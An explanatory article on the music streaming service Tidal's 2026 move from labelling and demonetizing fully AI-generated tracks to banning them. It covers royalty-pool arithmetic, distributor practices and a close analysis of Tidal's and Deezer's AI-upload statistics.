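# Why Tidal moved from labeling AI-generated music to banning it

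## How does music get onto Tidal, and how is it paid for?

On 24 November 2026, the music streaming service Tidal announced that from 9 December it would delete recordings made entirely by generative AI (software that produces new audio, text or images from a description) and stop accepting new ones. Giella (2026) reported the same day in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* that, by Tidal's own count, such recordings made up 43% of the tracks it had received over the previous 90 days.

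Tidal sells subscriptions to a large catalogue of recorded music, like Spotify and Apple Music. The Scandinavian company Aspiro launched it in 2010 according to Giella, or in 2014 according to Otterson (2015). The rapper Jay-Z bought the service in early 2015 for a reported $56 million and relaunched it with other musicians as co-owners. Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) describes the launch event, where Jay-Z stood beside many other stars, including Daft Punk in robot costume. Alicia Keys, another owner, called Tidal "the first-ever artist owned global music and entertainment platform". Fortune (2015) quoted her and also reported that critics thought $20 a month was too much for better sound that listeners wouldn't notice through ordinary earbuds. In 2021 the payments company Square, now called Block, bought a majority stake in a deal worth nearly $300 million.

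Tidal has marketed itself in much the same way through these changes of owner. 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* describes it as known for working with musicians and for audio quality, and ChannelNews' *Tidal Cracks Down On AI Music With New Labels And Royalty Ban* identifies its intended customers as audiophiles and music purists. Tidal has a smaller audience than Spotify, according to *Tidal Royalty Calculator*, a page from the music distributor LabelGrid, and *Tidal for Artists*, Orphiq's guide for musicians, though neither gives a number. Spotify reported 246 million subscribers in 2024, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*. Tidal has had no free, ad-supported tier since April 2024, so its streaming revenue comes from paying subscribers.

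### From a prompt to the catalogue

Someone can make a fully AI-generated track by typing a description, perhaps of a style and a mood, into a generator such as Suno or Udio, which returns a finished recording with a voice and instruments. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper on Spotify and cultural labor, calls this "almost instantaneous" and contrasts it with the days or weeks that a song can take a human musician. The comparison is rough, since some people write quickly and some users of generators throw away many attempts, but one person with a generator can still finish more recordings in an afternoon than a band can in a year. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, reports that Suno produced 94% of the recordings that Tidal has marked as fully AI-generated.

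Most independent musicians reach Tidal through a distributor, a company that sends recordings to many streaming services at once. Orphiq lists DistroKid, TuneCore and CD Baby as examples. The customer gives the distributor an audio file and its metadata, the information about the track such as its title and the artist's name, and the distributor delivers both to the services. Someone who makes music with an AI generator can use the same route without having Tidal in mind. Since one submission can reach many services, a small service can receive large numbers of AI-generated tracks that people aimed mainly at its larger rivals.

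Distributors are therefore the first that might stop or label an AI track, and their practices differ. Offstep asks customers to declare how much AI went into each track, and warns that it may compare the answer with an automated check. Offstep's *Understanding AI Usage Levels in Music Creation* left every track eligible to earn money whatever the answer, but noted that the streaming services might change their own rules. MusicHub, another distributor, gives extra scrutiny to recordings that are fully or mostly AI-generated, because questions about copyright and ownership are unsettled and because the streaming services expect distributors to meet their standards. A track held up at one distributor may well get through another. Declarations also depend on the honesty of customers, who may lose money by telling the truth.

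Once Tidal accepts the delivery, the track enters the catalogue, though it may not have any listeners. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) distinguishes the catalogue, which is what a service can play, from streams, which are what people have played. A track can cause problems without being streamed. It can turn up in search results, and if its metadata carries a real artist's name, it can appear among that artist's releases, where a fan may mistake it for new work.

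Recommendations can bring a track many more listeners than search can, because listeners don't have to know that it exists. Tidal's software picks music for each subscriber and refreshes most of its suggestions daily. In the summer of 2025, The Velvet Sundown, an AI act presented as a four-man psychedelic rock band, released two albums in quick succession. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the songs reached Spotify listeners through Discover Weekly, the service's personalized playlist, and through third-party playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Within a few weeks, the songs had millions of streams on Spotify. In June 2026, 404 Media found the act's music on Tidal as well.

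Independent artists can also bypass distributors and publish directly through Tidal Upload, which opened in late 2025. Their tracks sit beside a catalogue of 180 million songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL opens direct uploads for indie artists, but tracks won’t earn royalties*. People without a subscription can play them too. At launch the tool was free, open only to adults in the United States, and limited to 200 tracks per artist, according to MusicRadar's *No, your uploaded files do not earn royalties*. Streams of these tracks earn nothing, a rule Tidal also states on its help pages. Artists could instead earn $100 for each day that Tidal's editors featured a track on certain playlists. Since June 2026 they have also been able to sell downloads to fans, initially keeping 90% of the price before processing fees and tax, according to Block's *Tidal Launches Direct-to-Fan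 Sales Powered by Square* (2026).

The new ban covers both Upload and deliveries from distributors. But Upload has a 200-track limit and pays no royalties, so it is a poor tool for anyone who wants to make a living by releasing AI music in bulk. According to Houghton, the flood of AI music comes through distributors.

### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks

Tidal's rules depend on how much of a recording was generated by AI. If someone asks Suno for a sad country ballad about a closed factory and sends the result to a distributor unchanged, the track is fully AI-generated. If a singer writes and performs a ballad, then uses AI tools to extract the voice from a noisy rehearsal tape and balance the final mix, the track is AI-assisted, and Tidal will continue to accept it. Houghton includes both of these uses of AI among the examples of permitted help. The first, called stem separation,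 splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals and drums.

Much music falls between these two cases, and Tidal counts only recordings near the fully generated end as AI-generated. Its *AI Policy* help page, as it stood in August 2026, defines AI-generated recordings as those "wholly generated" with generative AI. Tidal concedes there that a track that is 99% AI-generated may go without a label. Under that wording, adding one real guitar part to a Suno recording might be enough to take it out of the category. The policy document Tidal published on 29 June, as quoted by TechRadar, had a broader definition that covered music "wholly or substantially generated" by AI. Tidal said it would act only on the narrower class for now because detection software is not yet reliable enough for the rest.

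Tidal's definition also applies only to recordings. Tidal takes no action over AI-generated compositions, so a band that performs a song written by a chatbot is within the rules. The case is less clear when a person pastes their own lyrics into Suno and delivers the result, but that recording seems to meet the definition because every sound on it is synthetic.

Outsiders can't always find out whether music is AI-generated by asking who made it. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* calls The Velvet Sundown wholly AI-generated on the word of a man who said he had created it. Michigan Public reports that a person who falsely claimed to be in the band when he spoke to Rolling Stone about its use of AI later admitted that he had made the whole thing up. The band certainly used AI, and its own page later described it as a synthetic project, but his testimony isn't evidence that AI generated every part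 of every track.

### The royalty pool

Tidal has no fixed price for a stream. The usual arrangement among streaming services is a royalty pool: the service sets aside part of its revenue and divides it among tracks in proportion to their streams. The Pudding (2022) illustrates the rule with a track that gets 30% of all streams and so gets 30% of the pot. As a formula:

payment for a track = P × (s ÷ S)

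Here P is the pool for the period, s is the number of streams of that track, and S is the number of streams of all tracks. The money goes to whoever holds the rights, often a record company or a distributor, which then pays the artist according to their contract. The per-stream rates quoted online are calculated afterward by dividing payouts by streams. For Tidal, LabelGrid cites outside estimates of roughly $0.008 to $0.015 per stream.

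Because only the share of streams counts, a musician's income can fall even when their audience holds steady. If people stream more of everything else, S grows and the musician's share shrinks. A track with no streams earns nothing from the pool, so even ten million unplayed AI tracks would not directly reduce human musicians' royalties. They could still do harm by making other music harder to find, but the people who uploaded them would not be paid for it.

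An invented example shows how much money is involved when AI tracks do find listeners. The pool is $1,000,000 and there are 100 million streams in total. Fully AI-generated tracks receive 1% of those streams, or one million, and a human musician receives 100,000. If Tidal pays for the AI tracks, they earn $10,000 and the musician earns $1,000. If Tidal demonetizes them, leaving them available but paying nothing, what everyone else earns depends on where the $10,000 goes.

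| Invented case | AI tracks receive | All other tracks receive | Musician with 100,000 streams receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal pays for AI tracks | $10,000 | $990,000 | $1,000.00 |
| No pay for AI tracks; their streams leave the total | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,010.10 |
| No pay for AI tracks; Tidal keeps their share | $0 | $990,000 | $1,000.00 |

In the middle case, the full pool is divided among only 99 million streams. If AI tracks have a share *a* of all streams, removing them multiplies everyone else's payment by 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). At a 1% share, each human musician gains only about 1%, while the people behind the AI tracks lose everything they would have earned.

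Before the ban, Tidal demonetized AI-generated music, and the middle case probably applied. Telecompaper's *Tidal bans music track submissions generated entirely by AI* is consistent with this, reporting that Tidal removed the tracks it had labeled "from the royalty pool". Tidal's own promise, as quoted by 404 Media, was only that it would "not knowingly attribute royalties" to such music, which would also be true in the last case. Spotify offers a precedent for sharing the money out. SoundGuys notes that under a 2023 policy overhaul, Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on songs with fewer than 1,000 streams a year and passed the money to more popular ones.

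All of this assumes that Tidal pools its subscribers' money, but it once planned a different system. In November 2021, Square's *TIDAL Launches Their First-Ever Free Music Tier* promised "fan-centered royalties" for the $19.99 subscription, starting in 2022. Under such a system, which the industry calls user-centric, each subscriber's money goes only to the tracks that subscriber played. Suppose a service has two subscribers who each contribute $10 to royalties. One plays 100 tracks by human musicians, and the other leaves AI tracks running for 900 streams. If the money is pooled, the AI tracks receive 90% of the $20, or $18. With user-centric payment, they receive only the second subscriber's $10.

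Whether Tidal ever paid anyone this way is uncertain. Music Business Worldwide later wrote that the system had launched. *Tidal ends direct artist payouts scheme* (Cooke, 2023) describes it as a plan that needed the record companies' consent and that Tidal had by then dropped. Music Week quoted Jesse Dorogusker, who ran Tidal at the time, as saying the company was "setting aside our current fan-centered royalties investigation", which seems closer to Cooke's version. Tidal did run a companion scheme that paid a bonus to each top-tier subscriber's most-played artist. It had enrolled 70,000 artists and distributed $500,000, an average of about $7 per artist, before Tidal ended it in 2023.

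LabelGrid, Orphiq, SoundGuys and the rival service SoundCloud all say that in 2026 Tidal pays from a common pool by share of total streams. All four are outsiders, so this is not certain without a current statement from Tidal. Pooling is still by far the more likely method, because it is the industry's normal practice and Tidal publicly gave up the alternative.

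## What did Tidal's policy of labels and no royalties do?

Tidal had said little in public about AI music until the summer of 2026, according to *TIDAL Introduces AI Policy, Bans Fully AI-Generated Tracks From Generating Royalties*, a blog post by the distributor iMusician. On 29 June, Tidal published a six-point policy, emailed a summary to its users and posted *Tidal’s introducing a new AI policy to protect artists and their fans* (2026), an essay by its editor-in-chief, Tony Gervino. Under the policy, Tidal would continue to accept fully AI-generated tracks, but it would label them and pay no royalties on them. It would remove such tracks if they impersonated artists, showed signs of fraud or broke its other rules.

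### The rules of 29 June

Tidal promised to show an "AI" badge beside every track that it judged fully AI-generated. It would use software to detect these tracks from their audio. According to TechRadar's *Tidal just drew a line in the sand on AI music*, Tidal said it was working with "an external partner" but wouldn't say whether it was using the detector that its French rival Deezer offers to other services.

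The same judgment determined whether a track could earn money. Tidal said its priority was to pay for "original works directly produced, written, and performed by people", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. But it withheld royalties only from fully AI-generated tracks. AfterDawn's *Tidal stops paying AI music creators* (2026) pointed out that even a small human contribution would therefore keep a track eligible. Hypebot's *TIDAL Moves Streaming's AI Debate From Ethics to Economics* (2026) wrongly reported that "primarily AI-generated" tracks would lose royalties, a rule that would have covered far more music.

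Tidal also barred fully AI-generated tracks from direct-to-fan sales, which it had opened to users of Tidal Upload that same month. Upload tracks already earned no royalties, so the sales ban was the part of the policy that could cost Upload users money.

Tidal's grounds for removing music went beyond impersonation. It said it wouldn't tolerate AI-generated music that exploits someone's name, likeness or music, deceives listeners, or "diminishes the quality of our service", which could cover almost anything. Its help page listed "unusual upload or streaming activity" as a possible sign of fraud, and Tidal reserved the right to decide whether someone was distributing music mainly to commit fraud. A person who delivered huge numbers of AI tracks therefore risked losing them even if every track carried an invented artist's name.

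Gervino promised automatic tools that would remove offending releases "immediately and on an ongoing basis". By 24 November, Tidal had taken down more than 65,000 flagged tracks that it suspected of impersonating artists' names, Giella reported. Some of those suspicions may have been wrong, since two acts can share a name innocently. Still, the removals show that Tidal was deleting large amounts of AI music before it announced a general ban.

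The last rule expected distributors to identify AI-generated music before delivering it to Tidal, which said it would "begin to enforce" this. Tidal argued that it shouldn't have to find and label such music alone. Distributors that already asked their customers about AI could pass on the answers with the rest of the metadata, but others would have to start asking or run their own detectors.

The music industry had no agreed way to make these declarations. In July, trade bodies including the RIAA and IFPI, which represent record companies, proposed two shared labels, "AI Generated" and "AI Assisted". Audio Advice's *Streaming Services Are Adding AI Labels to Your Music* (2026) notes that the scheme was voluntary and depended on people admitting they had used AI. Interspace Music warned on its blog that musicians who had used AI only as an aid could fall under the new rules if their metadata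 didn't show what they had contributed themselves.

The Velvet Sundown, an AI music act, released a cover of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You" on 28 June, a day before Tidal published the policy. 404 Media found that neither Tidal nor Spotify had labeled it. Under the policy, if Tidal's detector judged the whole recording synthetic, Tidal would label the track and pay nothing for its streams. It would probably leave the track up, because the act was using its own name and recording a cover isn't impersonation. Tidal didn't tell 404 Media whether it would do this, but said that its detection tools would determine how it treated particular tracks and artists from 15 July.

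### When the rules took effect

Accounts of when the policy started conflict, including Tidal's own. Music Business Worldwide reported that demonetization applied from 29 June, with labels and the removal of fraudulent tracks to follow on 15 July. That matches Tidal's policy document, which said "Starting today, AI-generated music will not be monetizable". But Tidal told 404 Media the same day that the effect on royalties would start on 15 July, and that it therefore had no numbers to share. Gervino's essay dates the whole policy to 15 July, and the help page, as it stood on 30 June, gave that date for both the labels and the loss of royalties. Most news coverage also used that date, including The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026).

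Tidal most likely adopted the rule on 29 June and began withholding money on 15 July, once it was using its detector to choose which tracks to label. Its reply to 404 Media was specifically about royalties and was meant to explain the timing, so it is stronger evidence than the words "starting today". Either way, the uncertainty affects only 16 days of streams.

Tidal seems to have introduced the labels on time. Audio Advice, a retailer of sound equipment, wrote in July that Tidal had begun using them, and by 9 August Tidal's help page described them in the present tense. When Tidal announced the ban on 24 November, the labels and demonetization had both been in effect for a little over four months.

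### What Tidal changed by August

Between 30 June and 9 August, Tidal rewrote the help page, adding separate answers for listeners and for artists and distributors.

| Subject | Help page on 30 June | Help page on 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | "Music" that is wholly AI-generated | "Recordings" that are wholly AI-generated; no action on compositions |
| Blocking AI tracks | No option mentioned | A setting that turns off all labeled recordings |
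| Reporting unlabeled tracks | No route mentioned | A support form |
| Appealing against a label | Contact Tidal Support | A support form, for people who "did not use AI" |
| Partly AI-generated tracks | Tidal will act on them when detectors improve | The same promise, with a warning that some will go unlabeled |

The setting made the biggest difference to listeners. Once a subscriber turned off AI-labeled recordings, those recordings would no longer play, and they would disappear from personalized recommendations as Tidal refreshed them. Album recommendations could take a few days to update, and labeled tracks would appear grayed out in the meantime. A listener quoted by iMusician had hoped for an option to hide AI music completely, and the setting came close to that.

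The setting for blocking AI music had two limits. Subscribers had to find it and change it themselves, so those who did nothing could still be recommended AI tracks. It also blocked only tracks that Tidal had labeled, so any the detector missed could still play for subscribers who had blocked AI music. Listeners could report these tracks through a new form, but most would have to identify them by ear.

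Musicians may have found the appeals process less welcoming in August than in June. In the first version, Tidal invited anyone who thought it had misidentified their music to contact support, and said it might consider information about how they had made it. In the second, it offered a form for people who believed the label was wrong and "did not use AI to create the recording". Read literally, that excludes someone who sang and played a song but used AI for one backing part, even though Tidal's rules allow such a track and labeling it would be a mistake. Perhaps Tidal worded the condition carelessly and would have heard the appeal anyway. Interspace Music had advised musicians to keep their project files and the separate recordings of each part as evidence, but these would help an AI-assisted musician only if Tidal agreed to look at them. Tidal did not say in either version how long an appeal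 would take, or whether it would pay back withheld royalties if the musician won.

The June wording, "music," left it unclear whether the rules applied to a song or to a recording of it, which are separate works and often have different owners. The August wording changed "music" to "recordings." Under it, The Velvet Sundown's Dolly Parton cover is subject to the rules if the recording is fully synthetic, even though Parton wrote the song. It isn't clear from the help page whether Parton would still receive anything from its streams as the songwriter.

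### Why Tidal accepted AI music in June

Bandcamp, an online store used by many independent musicians, had already announced a ban on AI music in January. Stereogum's *Tidal Says It Won’t Monetize AI-Generated Music* (2026) judged Tidal's plan closer to Apple Music's disclosure tags than to Bandcamp's ban. In the policy, Tidal justified its choice by saying that artists should be free to create with AI tools and listeners should be free to choose what they hear. A label serves the second aim fairly well, since listeners can't avoid AI music if they can't recognize it.

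Gervino wrote that Tidal was "not here to bash technological advancement" and asked, "who are we to tell an artist that they can’t experiment?" He listed things that AI could help musicians do, such as understand their fans, automate routine work, get past a creative block or build their own instruments.

He said he acted because Tidal's inboxes were "inundated" with completely AI-generated music that impersonated existing artists "purely for financial gain". He also said that many artists were finding it harder to maintain the connection with fans that their income depends on, and that many subscribers had told Tidal they didn't want to hear fully AI-generated music or have it recommended to them. He argued that AI would not inevitably take over music and people's recommendations if companies took stronger steps to control it. In a statement quoted by the technology outlet Stuff, Tidal said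 its standards were meant "to protect artists, their craft, and inform listeners".

Gervino gave no figures for any of this. His complaint was also narrower than the policy, because it was only about people who copy real artists for money. The removal rule dealt with them. Demonetization also applied to acts that copied nobody and disclosed their use of AI, such as Breaking Rust, whose Tidal biography identified it as AI-generated country music. To justify withholding Breaking Rust's royalties, Tidal had to rely on its other principle, that royalties should go to work made by people. The subscribers who complained needed a way to avoid AI tracks, which Tidal didn't include in the June announcement but added as a setting in August.

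In the policy, Tidal left open whether music from "fairly and properly licensed models" should earn royalties. A licensed model here is a generator whose maker has permission from rightsholders to use their recordings. If the rightsholders have agreed to this use and receive a share of the proceeds, it is harder to argue that paying royalties on the generated music unfairly takes money from them. Tidal said the debate would continue as rightsholders and AI companies worked out their licenses.

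Those arrangements were far from settled. In May, Spotify had announced a deal with Universal, the record company, that would let fans generate covers and remixes of songs. But Universal was suing Suno, and Sony was suing both Suno and Udio, according to Zinstrel's *TIDAL Says Fully AI-Generated Music Won't Earn Royalties* (2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI music. Nearly 1,300 creators had joined a separate case brought by independent artists. For the time being, Tidal paid nothing for fully AI-generated tracks, whether or not the generator was licensed.

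### Objections to the policy

Many listeners were pleased. iMusician quoted a Reddit user who called the policy a "Big W for Tidal", meaning a win, and found similar views throughout the discussion. Another user pointed out that someone could get around the policy by making an AI song, recording themselves playing the triangle in the background, and collecting royalties on a track with no label.

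Tidal more or less conceded this in its August answer about tracks that are 99% AI-generated. It accepted the gap to avoid false positives, which are human-made tracks that a detector wrongly marks as AI. That choice is defensible, because a looser definition that caught the song with the triangle would also put more human musicians at risk of losing their income by mistake. The drawback is that the people most determined to evade the rule can do so most easily.

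Tidal's remedy was to extend the rules later to "substantially" AI-generated music. In the policy document, as TechRadar quotes it, Tidal promised to extend the label, but on the help page it promised to "expand actions", which would presumably include withholding royalties. Zinstrel asked what the threshold would be and who would set it, but Tidal had not answered by August.

The threshold mattered a great deal to people who make music with AI. Zinstrel cited a survey by the Sonic Intelligence Academy of what it called serious, charted AI music creators. About 90% of them used Suno, but only 19% classified their own work as fully AI-generated, and the rest described it as AI-assisted or a hybrid. These creators used their own definitions, whereas Tidal told 404 Media that a track was wholly AI-generated if generative AI had made every component. Someone who writes lyrics for Suno to sing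 might call the result a hybrid, while Tidal's detector could mark it as fully generated.

One reader of Zinstrel described generating many fragments of sound with AI, then cutting them up, combining pieces from different attempts, rearranging them and mixing the result, sometimes over a month. The track seems to meet Tidal's definition because every fragment comes from a generator, yet a person has made hundreds of decisions about how it sounds. Producers of electronic music work similarly with samples and software instruments, and no streaming service refuses to pay them for it. Under Tidal's rule, this work makes no difference because the only test is where the sound came from.

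Zinstrel did not object to demonetization in general, but did object to the ban on direct sales, asking why Tidal should stop a fan from buying a labeled track. This is a good objection. Royalties from the common pool come at the expense of other musicians, but a fan who spends $5 on a download takes nothing from the pool and, if the label is visible, has not been deceived. Tidal could reply that it wanted to remove every financial reason to flood the service with AI tracks, but direct sales are a poor way to profit from a flood because each one requires a willing buyer. Gervino's essay offers no separate argument for the ban on direct sales.

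Some musicians thought Tidal was solving the wrong problem. The musician who writes the newsletter dadadrummer described the main provisions as "baseline rules that all platforms should follow", but argued that streaming services depend on volume and could still profit from AI music that they didn't pay for. This argument applies less to Tidal than to a service with advertising, because Tidal earns its streaming revenue from subscriptions. Extra tracks bring in nothing unless they attract or retain subscribers, and Gervino had just said that many subscribers disliked this music. Tidal would have profited directly if it had kept the royalties it withheld, but it probably left that money in the pool for everyone else.

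The newsletter also complained that streaming paid musicians too little even before Suno became known, and that Spotify had already stopped paying on 88% of its tracks, including many of the writer's own. This complaint is harder to answer, because Tidal's policy did not increase the amount of subscribers' money that went to royalties. Demonetizing AI-generated tracks could only divide the same pool among fewer tracks.

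Hypebot saw the policy as a shift from arguing about the ethics of AI music to removing the financial incentive to upload it. The Next Web's *TIDAL will strip royalties from AI-generated music* (2026) treated it as a test of whether demonetization would slow AI uploads. If it did, larger services might copy the policy, and if it didn't, the industry would need another answer. Judging the result would require a count of AI deliveries from before 15 July, and Tidal hadn't published that count. According to Zinstrel, Tidal had described its daily intake only as "overwhelming".

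## How many AI-generated tracks was Tidal receiving?

Tidal released its counts of AI-generated tracks on 24 November, some in its statement about the ban and some in posts on X by Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal at its owner, Block. The table combines the figures Houghton reported with those in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026).

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
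| 43% | Fully AI-generated tracks as a share of all deliveries over the previous 90 days |
| More than 60% | The same share on a single day, 6 November |
| About 27 million | Tracks in the catalogue with an AI label, or 6.3% of the catalogue |
| 94% | Share of the labeled tracks that Tidal attributes to Suno |
| 96% | Share of the labeled tracks that had no streams in the last three months |
| About 29 million | Tracks that Andersen expects Tidal to delete by early 2027 |
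| 80,000 to 85,000 | Tracks that Andersen expects Tidal to refuse each day |

The 43% and the 60% are shares of deliveries, the 6.3% is a share of the catalogue, and the 94% and 96% are shares of the labeled tracks. None of these figures measures how much of what Tidal's subscribers play is AI-generated.

All of Tidal's counts come from its detector, which Houghton and Boles identify as the work of Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French music research institute. If the company is right that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human-made tracks, false positives hardly affect the totals. Any AI-generated tracks it misses would make the true numbers higher. Tidal also leaves partly AI-generated tracks unlabeled, so the 43% figure does not measure how much new music involves AI.

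### Deliveries

Andersen's estimate of daily refusals makes it possible to work out how much music reaches Tidal altogether. If 80,000 to 85,000 tracks are 43% of a day's deliveries, then the total is between:

80,000 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 186,000 tracks a day

85,000 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 198,000 tracks a day

The detector did not mark the remaining 106,000 to 113,000 tracks a day. Over 90 days, the AI tracks add up to between 7.2 million and 7.65 million, more than a quarter of all the tracks Tidal has labeled.

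This assumes Andersen's estimate matches the 90-day average. If deliveries of AI music rose during the autumn and Andersen had the latest rate in mind, the total would be somewhat lower.

The figure for 6 November, more than 60%, is much less informative. Giella reported that Tidal called it the greatest influx of AI music it had seen. If Tidal received its usual total that day, at least 112,000 tracks were AI-generated. If only the number of AI tracks rose, there were at least 159,000 of them, about twice their daily average. One distributor clearing a backlog could cause a jump like that.

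Some coverage treated the peak as the normal level. *Tidal bans 100% AI-generated music in a first for major streaming services* (Hazell, 2026) states in its summary line that the ban came "after fully AI uploads to the platform exceeded 60 per cent", without mentioning there that this was one day. A single day at 60% barely changes a 90-day average. If every day counted equally, the other 89 days would still average 42.8%.

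### The catalogue

AI tracks can make up 43% of deliveries but only 6.3% of the catalogue because the catalogue includes decades of music from before these generators existed. Without a ban, another year at Andersen's rate would have added 29 to 31 million more AI tracks and raised their share of the catalogue from 6.3% to between 11% and 12%.

The 6.3% has a problem of its own, however. It implies a surprisingly large catalogue:

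27 million ÷ 0.063 ≈ 429 million tracks

Allowing for rounding in both numbers, the result is between about 417 and 440 million. When Tidal opened its Upload tool in late 2025, Music Business Worldwide put its catalogue at 180 million songs. Even if Tidal had accepted 198,000 tracks a day for the next year, it would have added only about 72 million, for a total near 250 million.

Perhaps the two totals count different things. The same recording can appear on a single, an album and several compilations, and a database may list each appearance as a separate track, while Tidal may count it once in an advertisement. The 180 million may also have been out of date when Tidal gave it. The percentage may not have come from Tidal, since Houghton presents it as part of Andersen's data and Boles credits it to Music Business Worldwide.

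The AI share depends on the catalogue total used. Labeled tracks would be about 11% of a catalogue of 250 million tracks and 15% of one of 180 million. The 6.3% figure is probably still the best, because whoever calculated it likely counted labeled tracks and all tracks in the same way. *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026), a guest column by Justin Ray in Hypebot, gives a similar estimate for Spotify, a larger service, putting AI music at about 5.1% of its catalogue.

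Most of the 27 million tracks probably reached Tidal before it had any rules about AI. At 80,000 to 85,000 a day, about 11 million AI tracks would have arrived in the 132 days between 15 July, when Tidal was due to start labeling, and 24 November. The other 16 million must have been there already, which means Tidal ran its detector over its existing catalogue as well as new deliveries. If the daily rate was lower in July than in November, the number already there was even larger.

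Suno's 94% share of the labeled tracks comes to about 25.4 million. All other generators, including Udio and Google's Lyria, account for about 1.6 million. The detector identifies each track's generator by traces left in the audio, so Suno's share would be too high if the detector recognizes Suno's tracks more reliably than its competitors'. But even if it missed nine of every ten tracks from other generators, Suno would still have made about 61% of the total.

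### Why 27 million labels became 29 million deletions

News reports disagree about how many tracks Tidal will delete. *Tidal bans AI-generated music, plans to delete 27m songs* (The Irish Times, 2026) and *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) use the number of tracks already labeled. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Houghton and Landymore, 2026) uses Andersen's forecast. Boles noticed the difference and found no report that explained it.

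New deliveries explain most of the two million tracks. Tidal announced the ban 15 days before it was due to take effect and kept accepting AI tracks until then. At 80,000 to 85,000 a day, Tidal would receive about 1.2 to 1.3 million tracks in that time, which leaves 700,000 to 800,000 unexplained.

Rounding could explain the rest of the gap. If the true numbers were 27.4 million and 28.6 million, for example, the gap would be only 1.2 million. The count of labeled tracks may also have been slightly out of date when Tidal released it, since nine or ten more days of deliveries would make up the difference. Or Andersen may have expected to find more AI tracks during the removals, by rescanning parts of the catalogue or using distributors' declarations. Stereogum reported that Tidal will remove tracks that distributors have marked as fully AI-generated as well as those its own tools detect.

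The two figures don't appear to conflict. The 27 million figure describes the catalogue around the time of the announcement, and the 29 million figure is a forecast of what Tidal will have deleted when it finishes.

### Listening

If 96% of the 27 million labeled tracks had no streams in three months, then about 25.9 million went unplayed in that period and about 1.1 million had at least one stream. In a post on X that Landymore quotes, Andersen wrote that 96% of AI-generated songs "receive zero plays at all". That claim goes further than the statistic, because the 96% would include any track that people had played only before those three months.

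Leaving out recent arrivals makes little difference to the share of tracks that went unplayed. More than seven million tracks had arrived during the previous 90 days, so they had less time to find a listener. But even if nobody had played any of them, and all 1.1 million tracks with streams were older, between 94% and 95% of the older tracks would still have gone unplayed.

A more serious gap is that Tidal did not give the same figure for human-made tracks. Plenty of music by unknown musicians also goes three months without a play, particularly on a small service, so the 96% alone can't show how much less popular AI music is. Ray's column gives a similar number for Spotify, where 93% of AI tracks receive "few, if any, streams", but it doesn't include a figure for human-made tracks either.

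In closing, Houghton misstated the statistic, describing AI music as noise "that 96% of listeners ignore". The 96% is a share of tracks, not listeners, so in principle every Tidal subscriber could have played one of the other 1.1 million.

The 96% figure also doesn't measure how much of Tidal's streaming goes to AI music. It would be the same whether the 1.1 million tracks averaged ten streams each, for a total of about 11 million in three months, or 1,000 each, for a total of more than a billion.

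The nearest evidence is from Deezer, which has published counts since early 2025. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put fully AI-generated music at 1% to 3% of streams in April 2026. Deezer also judged 85% of this music's streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, usually meaning that bots had played it. If that proportion still held, genuine listening to AI tracks was about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

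Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in deliveries. Associated Press' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* put AI music's share of streams at about 0.5% in 2025, though, and that share had at least doubled by the following April. Because bots account for so many of those streams, the increase is weak evidence that people had come to like AI music.

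AI-generated music can reach many people even with a small share of streams. Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users believed they had none (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

AI music's share of listening could be higher or lower on Tidal than on Deezer. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations for everyone and credits its measures for the low share. Tidal removed them only for subscribers who changed a setting, which gave AI music more chances to reach listeners. But Tidal's customers pay for high-quality sound, so the service may attract fewer people who would choose a Suno track, and perhaps fewer bots.

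### Growth since January 2025

Tidal has released no earlier count to compare with its 43%, so the table uses Deezer's figures to show how quickly the problem grew. The early counts come from AAA Backstage's *AI-Generated Music Now Accounts for 28% of Daily Uploads on Deezer*, and the first percentage comes from Associated Press. The figures for November 2025 and April 2026 come from Deezer (2025) and Deezer's April release. Those for January 2026 come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the June count comes from Boles. The last column is calculated from the other two.

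| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day at Deezer | Share of deliveries | All other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | About 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | – | – |
| September 2025 | More than 30,000 | 28% | About 77,000 |
| November 2025 | About 50,000 | 34% | About 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
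| June 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | – | – |

In July 2026, AI tracks passed half of Deezer's daily deliveries for the first time, according to Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026). The daily number of AI tracks may have leveled off after that. In October, 송's *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다* (2026) still put it at nearly 90,000, though this could be the June figure repeated.

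Deliveries of AI music grew about ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026, while deliveries of everything else stayed roughly level. Part of such a rise could come from a detector catching tracks it used to miss, but not all of it, because Deezer's total intake also rose, from about 100,000 tracks a day to about 170,000 by April 2026, and that total includes tracks the detector misses. The increase of about 70,000 is close to the 65,000 additional AI tracks that Deezer counted.

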